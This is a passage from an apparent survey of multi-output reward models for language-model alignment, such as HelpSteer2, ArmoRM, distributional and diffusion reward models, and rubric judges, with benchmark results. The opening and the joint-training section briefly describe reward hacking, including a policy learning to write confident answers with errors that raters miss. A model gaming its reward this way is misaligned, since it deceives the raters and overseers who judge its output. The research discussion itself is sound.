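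According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. New feedback works best when raters can see what has gone wrong. In the opening example with $\beta = 0.2$, the policy gives the long answer 71% of the time. Raters who compare it with the shorter answer at (7, 5) will prefer the shorter one, and their labels will teach the reward model to value brevity. If the policy has instead learned to write confident answers with errors that raters don't check for, the new labels will favour those answers again.

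## Do reward models with several outputs recover what one score loses?

Asking more people which of two answers is better yields more of the same kind of information. Richer feedback can record other kinds, and a reward model trained on it can have several outputs, such as a score for each attribute, a range of scores for each answer, or verdicts on a list of written criteria. These designs recover different information, but researchers have mostly compared them by how well they predict overall preferences, the one task a single score already does.

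### A score for each attribute

The most direct approach is to ask raters about each attribute separately. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia had about 1,000 US raters grade responses from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It then trained a language model with five outputs to predict the grades by minimising the squared error. The developer can see which attributes earned a high score and can change their weights later. The grades also have a fixed scale, so a 4 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another. Bradley–Terry rewards can't be compared across prompts in this way because they have no common zero.

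Some of the five attributes overlapped heavily. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so one nearly determined the other, while helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06. Agreement between raters also varied by attribute. After several rounds of clearer instructions and filtering, weighted kappa was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence and for complexity. To reach even that level, Nvidia and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations, many of them because raters disagreed. The dataset therefore scores each attribute separately but loses much of the variation between raters.

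To train a policy, the team needed one number again, and used

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

It chose these weights without input from the raters, because they best separated good responses from bad ones in RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher.

A later experiment suggests that the extra attributes add little to the prediction of overall preferences. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both grades and comparisons for the same responses and trained every model from the same 70-billion-parameter base. On RewardBench, the model with five attributes scored 92.4, a model trained only on the helpfulness grades scored 93.0, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. The best results came from combining the two kinds of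 data. A Bradley–Terry model that started from the helpfulness model and was trained with more weight on strong preferences scored 93.7. But RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better response overall, so it doesn't measure how well a model keeps the attributes apart.

Raters comparing responses in that experiment could also answer that neither was valid. Such answers could reveal acceptance limits like group C's, but the researchers excluded them from the data.

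### Weights that depend on the prompt

Fixed weights treat a maths problem and a dangerous request alike. ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, predicts 19 attributes and adds a small network, the gate, that reads the prompt and decides how much each attribute should count. The score is

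$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the score for attribute $i$, and the weights $g_i$ are never negative and add up to 1. The term with $r_{\text{verb}}$, the verbosity score, corrects for long answers getting higher grades on most attributes. The researchers set each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected attribute is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes a bias towards length, but it also penalises answers that are long because they are complete.

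The gate learns from ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a single-score model of the same size and 89.3 for a HelpSteer2 model with 340 billion parameters. The comparison with the single-score model doesn't isolate the effect of the attributes, because ArmoRM started from that model and trained further on other data.

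The gate takes only the prompt as input and is trained on pooled labels, so two users who ask the same question get the same weights even if their preferences differ. A weighted sum can also do worse than an unrestricted score. In the running example, an ordinary reward model ranks R first, but no weighted sum fitted to the same labels does.

Separate outputs do allow rules other than a sum. A developer who knows about group C's limit can discard answers with a predicted accuracy below 6 and then apply the group's equal weights to the rest, which selects R.

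### Training on grades and comparisons together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use attribute grades to make a single score harder to exploit. Their model has one shared representation $f(x,y)$ of each response, from which it calculates both an overall score and a set of attribute scores. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

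$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w^\top (f(x,y^+) - f(x,y^-))\big)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|W^\top f(x,y) - g\big\|^2.$$

The first is the Bradley–Terry loss for the overall score, with weights $w$. The second is the squared error in predicting the raters' grades $g$, with weights $W$. Both depend on $f$, so training on errors in the attribute scores also changes the features used to compute the overall score. The comparisons and the grades can come from different responses.

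The researchers tested the design by optimising against it on prompts from a different source than the training data, then scoring the results with a separate reference reward model. This check can't reveal an attribute that both models leave out. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the reference score kept rising under joint training, but it fell at some point for two earlier methods meant to prevent reward hacking, one during reinforcement learning and the other when picking the best of many responses. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter model, an ordinary reward model showed no clear reward hacking in this test, though joint training still gave better results.

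Joint training also improved both the overall score and the attribute scores on RewardBench. With 40,000 comparisons, the smaller model's overall score rose from 64.2 to 71.0, and the larger model's attribute scores rose from 66.0 to 79.9. During optimisation, the overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Extra attributes can therefore be useful in training even if the developer uses only the overall score afterwards.

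Zhang and colleagues explain this with a theorem that a response's average attribute score is at least $c$ times its overall score minus a constant $\varepsilon$. But any two bounded scores satisfy such an inequality if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

### Preference directions without attribute labels

Grading attributes is expensive, and someone has to name them first. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for dimensions of preference in ordinary comparisons instead. A language model represents each response as a long list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$. For every comparison, they subtract the rejected response's list from the preferred one's:

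$$z = \phi(x,y^+) - \phi(x,y^-).$$

Principal component analysis then finds the perpendicular directions along which $z$ varies most. Each direction serves as a separate reward, and a 2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 of them. To adapt to a new user, the method collects a few of that user's comparisons, calculates the Bradley–Terry loss $L_i$ of each direction on them, and gives direction $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{-L_i}$.

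The researchers extracted directions from 550,000 comparisons, kept the top 100, and tested them on five specific preferences, such as humour and scientific rigour. With five example comparisons for each preference, average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for a single score trained on the same data. Using 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, gave 84.8%, so nearly three quarters of the improvement came from having many directions and a few examples from the user, and the rest came from using principal component analysis to choose the directions.

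The raters' choices have almost no influence on the directions, so the directions don't represent the raters' different tastes. The analysis depends on the average of $zz^\top$, which would stay the same if a rater had made the opposite choice, because $z$ would only change sign. The choices matter only because the method first subtracts the average $z$. The directions show how responses in the dataset differ, and the new user's examples show which of those differences matter to that user. This is consistent with the finding that anonymous comparisons can't identify types of rater.

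The result also depends on how varied the responses are. In the running example, the difference between any two answers is a multiple of (2, −3), so the analysis would find only one direction and could not separate accuracy from brevity. With real data, the directions are unlabeled. Luo and colleagues did not examine them individually, and they warn that some could represent harmful preferences.

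### A range of scores for each answer

Other designs try to preserve disagreement about a response instead of its attributes. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that the fitted score follows the Borda count, propose distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model gives each response a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and predicts that response $a$ beats response $b$ with probability

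$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response gets a large $\sigma$ if it often loses to poor answers and often beats good ones. A second version, called categorical, gives each response a probability for every level on a fixed scale of scores.

They tested both versions on the helpfulness and harmlessness labels in HH-RLHF. $r^2$ measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between responses, with the rest due to hidden context. For the first version, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data thus revealed hidden context, although the data didn't record which question each rater had answered.

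The next table shows how the models trained on the combined data ranked pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, and how often they picked the more helpful response to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Harmful response ranked above safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and standard deviation, using the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
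| Categorical, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the rankings worse when the researchers ranked responses by its mean. The rankings improved when they used a more cautious measure, the 1% quantile, which is the value that 99% of the distribution exceeds. Suppose a harmful but helpful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking by the mean puts the harmful answer first, but ranking by the 1% quantile puts the refusal first, at −0.2 compared with −2.7. These results describe a reward model's rankings, and the researchers did not train a chatbot to see how often it would give harmful answers.

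Using the cautious rule also involves deciding whose judgments count. In the college-admissions example, if leaving out the Pell Grant information is worth 0 to every customer, including it is worth −1 to 80% of them, so the rule leaves it out, as the Borda count does. If including it is worth 0 instead, leaving it out is worth −10 to the low-income students, so the rule includes it. Like the max-min rule, the cautious rule needs a zero point that comparisons don't provide.

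Distributional preference learning also doesn't show why labels conflict. A large $\sigma$ could mean that raters form opposing camps or that each chooses almost at random. The formula also assumes that the values of two responses are independent, although the same rater judges both.

### Distributions with several peaks

A normal curve has one peak, so it fits badly when people split into two opposing groups. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues instead use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Each sample is a set of 19 attribute scores for a response, and 32 samples approximate a distribution that can have any shape. The model learns from ArmoRM's collection of 569,000 graded responses, so the training data directly show how grades vary.

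They compared its outputs with HelpSteer2 ratings from before disagreements were removed. The model predicted several peaks for helpfulness in 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, and in 63.2% of those that got both low and high ratings. The predictions therefore track human disagreement, but they also suggest distinct groups of raters in many cases where raters largely agreed. On one measure of distance, the predicted distributions for correctness were closer to the ratings than a single average distribution used for all responses, but on two others they were slightly further away.

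The spread can help a developer decide when to trust the model. When the model skipped the 30% of pairs whose two distributions overlapped most, its accuracy at picking the more helpful response rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. A single-score model could also skip pairs with nearly equal scores, so part of this gain may not require a distribution. When the model had to judge every pair, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised its accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points.

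Across five benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2, compared with 62.3 for ArmoRM, which used the same data and the same underlying language model. The original single-score version of that language model also beat ArmoRM, averaging 64.3. The three models ranked in the same order when used for reinforcement learning. On MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, the policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8, compared with 73.6 for the single-score model and 71.5 for ArmoRM.

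Even a perfectly accurate distribution of ratings for each answer doesn't show who gave which rating. Suppose half the raters give answer X a 0 and the other half give it a 4, and the same is true of answer Y. If the same people like both answers, no one prefers one to the other, but if the people who like X dislike Y, everyone has a preference. The two distributions are identical in both cases, so a developer who wants to personalise answers also needs to know which ratings came from the same person.

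### Written criteria

Rubric-based rewards replace hidden weights with text that people can read. In OpenRS, which *Open Rubric System* introduces, a language model that has had no special training as a judge works through four steps:

1. It lists the main differences between two responses.
2. It writes criteria that fit those differences and gives each a weight, following a general guideline called a meta-rubric.
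3. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 if the first is much worse to 2 if it is much better.
4. A separate calculation takes the weighted average of these verdicts.

When comparing P with R, the judge might give accuracy a weight of 3 and brevity a weight of 2, and rate P one step better on accuracy and two steps worse on brevity. The weighted average is (3 × 1 − 2 × 2)/5 = −0.2, a slight preference for R. Because the criteria can change from pair to pair, the verdicts don't have to fit one score per response and could even represent a majority cycle. In reinforcement learning, the system compares each response with one drawn at random from the same batch and adds or subtracts points for requirements a program can check, such as a word limit.

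People still influence the weights through about 2,000 human-labeled comparisons. An automated search edits the meta-rubric so that the judge's verdicts match those labels more often. The score on RewardBench v2, a harder successor to RewardBench, was 85.4 with the hand-written meta-rubric and 90.7 with the edited one. The written criteria are therefore partly another way of fitting pooled preferences, but a person can read and change them.

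OpenRS averaged 89.4 on four benchmarks with a 235-billion-parameter judge, compared with 84.3 for the best open single-score model. The models differ greatly in size, so a fairer comparison uses the same 8-billion-parameter base for both. On that base, OpenRS averaged 82.6 and the single-score model 77.6, but the single-score model did better on two of the four benchmarks.

The researchers also trained the same policy with each kind of reward. It averaged 71.3 over five tests with OpenRS and 68.4 with a single-score model. Most of the difference came from JudgeMark, where the policy scored 54.4 with OpenRS and 43.8 with the single-score model. It scored slightly lower with OpenRS on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence (81.2 versus 82.2). Comparing responses in pairs seems to help, since the policy averaged 69.4 when the judge instead graded each response alone, as in many of the rubric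 experiments where quality fell.

### Policies that take the user's weights as input

All the designs so far can still end in one policy that treats everyone alike. Directional Preference Alignment, by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, trains one policy to follow weights that the user writes into its instructions. With two attributes, the user gives a pair of numbers $v = (v_1, v_2)$ whose squares add up to 1, and the policy tries to maximise

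$$v_1 \cdot \text{helpfulness} + v_2 \cdot \text{verbosity}.$$

A user who enters (0.8, −0.6) wants helpful answers but dislikes long ones.

Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model, in four rounds. In each round after the first, they picked five sets of weights for every prompt, generated 16 responses for each set, and trained the model on the response with the highest weighted score. According to their own reward model, the result offered better combinations of helpfulness and brevity than DPO or SteerLM, an earlier method. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, it beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. They suggest that the two judges have different preferences. The helpfulness grades came from GPT-4 rather than from people, so the experiment shows that users can control the trade-off, but not that they would be satisfied with the responses.

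A weighted sum also limits what a user can ask for. In the running example, a member of group C who honestly enters equal weights for accuracy and brevity gets Q, the answer they reject. If they give accuracy more than 60% of the total weight, they get P, their second choice, but no weights give them R. SteerLM avoids this by having users enter target values instead of weights, so a member of group C could ask for accuracy 7 and brevity 5. However, users may then request impossible combinations, such as a very helpful summary of a play in very few words, and the results are hard to predict.

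### Who chooses the weights?

The main objection to all these designs is that training a policy still requires scalarisation, a rule that turns the outputs into one number. If a change makes answers more accurate but longer, training has to either encourage or discourage it, depending on how much brevity to give up for accuracy. With ordinary comparisons, the raters decide this together, though the Borda count can distort their views, whereas with several outputs someone else often decides it.

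| Design | How the outputs become one number | What determines the weights |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Weighted sum of three attributes | The designers, using a benchmark |
| ArmoRM | Weighted sum that varies with the prompt | A network fitted to pooled comparisons |
| Principal component analysis | Weighted sum of directions | A few comparisons from the user |
| Distributional preference learning | Mean or low quantile | The designers |
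| Diffusion Reward Models | Average over samples and all 19 attributes | The designers, who weight attributes equally |
| OpenRS | Weighted average of verdicts, plus checks | A judge model that follows a written guideline |
| Directional Preference Alignment | Weighted sum of attributes | The user |

Weighting the attributes equally is also a choice. The diffusion model averages 19 attributes, including verbosity, so a longer answer can score higher for its length alone.

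It matters that the designer, rather than the raters, sets the weights, because different weights produce different winners. In the running example, the raters' pooled labels favour R, but a designer who uses a weighted sum will select P or Q, depending on the weights. One of those two is an answer that 30% of raters reject.

Defenders of these designs can reply that people can inspect and change a visible weighting. The HelpSteer2 formula, for example, gives 76% of the total weight to helpfulness and correctness, which raters graded almost identically, and none to verbosity. Someone who wants short answers can see that the formula leaves out length and propose another. A single-score reward model might have the same bias, but finding it would take experiments. Wang, Xiong and colleagues make a similar case for ArmoRM, arguing that if a developer sees that 60% of a response's score comes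 from its length, they can remove that part.

This is a good reply for a short formula or a written rubric. It is weaker for ArmoRM's gate, whose weights change with every prompt, and weaker still for unnamed principal components. Even a readable label can mislead, since an output called "correctness" only predicts the grades that raters gave, including their mistakes. People outside the company can inspect the weights only if the company publishes them. Unless the policy accepts weights as input, changing the weights requires retraining the policy.

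Letting users choose the weights avoids imposing one weighting on everyone and, like a menu of models, gives users little reason to misstate their preferences. But this works only for choices that mainly affect the user. If harmlessness were adjustable, someone who wanted dangerous instructions could set its weight to zero. The developer would have to restrict the available weights or impose a separate limit, as in Safe RLHF.

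### Where the older results stand now

The best results from 2024 are no longer close to the top. The next table gives RewardBench v2 scores from *Open Rubric System* and, for the diffusion model, from Wang and colleagues.

| Reward model | Year | Output | RewardBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 2024 | 19 attributes | 66.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 2024 | One score | 76.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 2025 | One score | 78.2 |
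| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Llama 3.1) | 2025 | One score | 84.1 |
| Diffusion model with 19 attributes, 8B | 2026 | Distribution | 65.6 |
| OpenRS, 8B judge | 2026 | Verdicts on criteria | 75.1 |
| OpenRS, 235B judge | 2026 | Verdicts on criteria | 90.7 |

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, the final model from the HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, led the original RewardBench in October 2024 with a score of 94.1. The two Skywork models show that a small single-score model can outscore both a much larger one and most designs with several outputs. The one based on Qwen3 was trained on 26 million comparisons, so the amount and quality of data may matter more here than the type of output. Several successors to distributional preference learning, which dates from 2023, also predict a normal curve, a set of quantiles or a set of categories. The four that Wang and colleagues tested averaged between 60.1 and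 67.0 on their five benchmarks, while the Qwen3-based Skywork model averaged 76.9.

These rankings measure agreement with one verdict per comparison, not how well a model separates attributes or adapts to a particular user. Researchers still use the older attribute models to study those abilities. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) turns HelpSteer2's grades into many targets and tests how well a system can aim for each. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains policies on mixtures of ArmoRM's outputs and evaluates them on five attributes, including three not used in training.

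Less is known about the reward models behind leading commercial chatbots. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that most developers, including those of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, gave few details about their preference data. The 2026 benchmark tables cover published reward models, not the ones companies use internally. Among publicly documented models, Meta's Llama 2 combined several rewards by a fixed rule in 2023, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade used a single score in 2025. *Open Rubric System*, from an Alibaba team that works on applications of the company's Qwen models, tests its criteria on an in-house policy but describes a single score as the norm.
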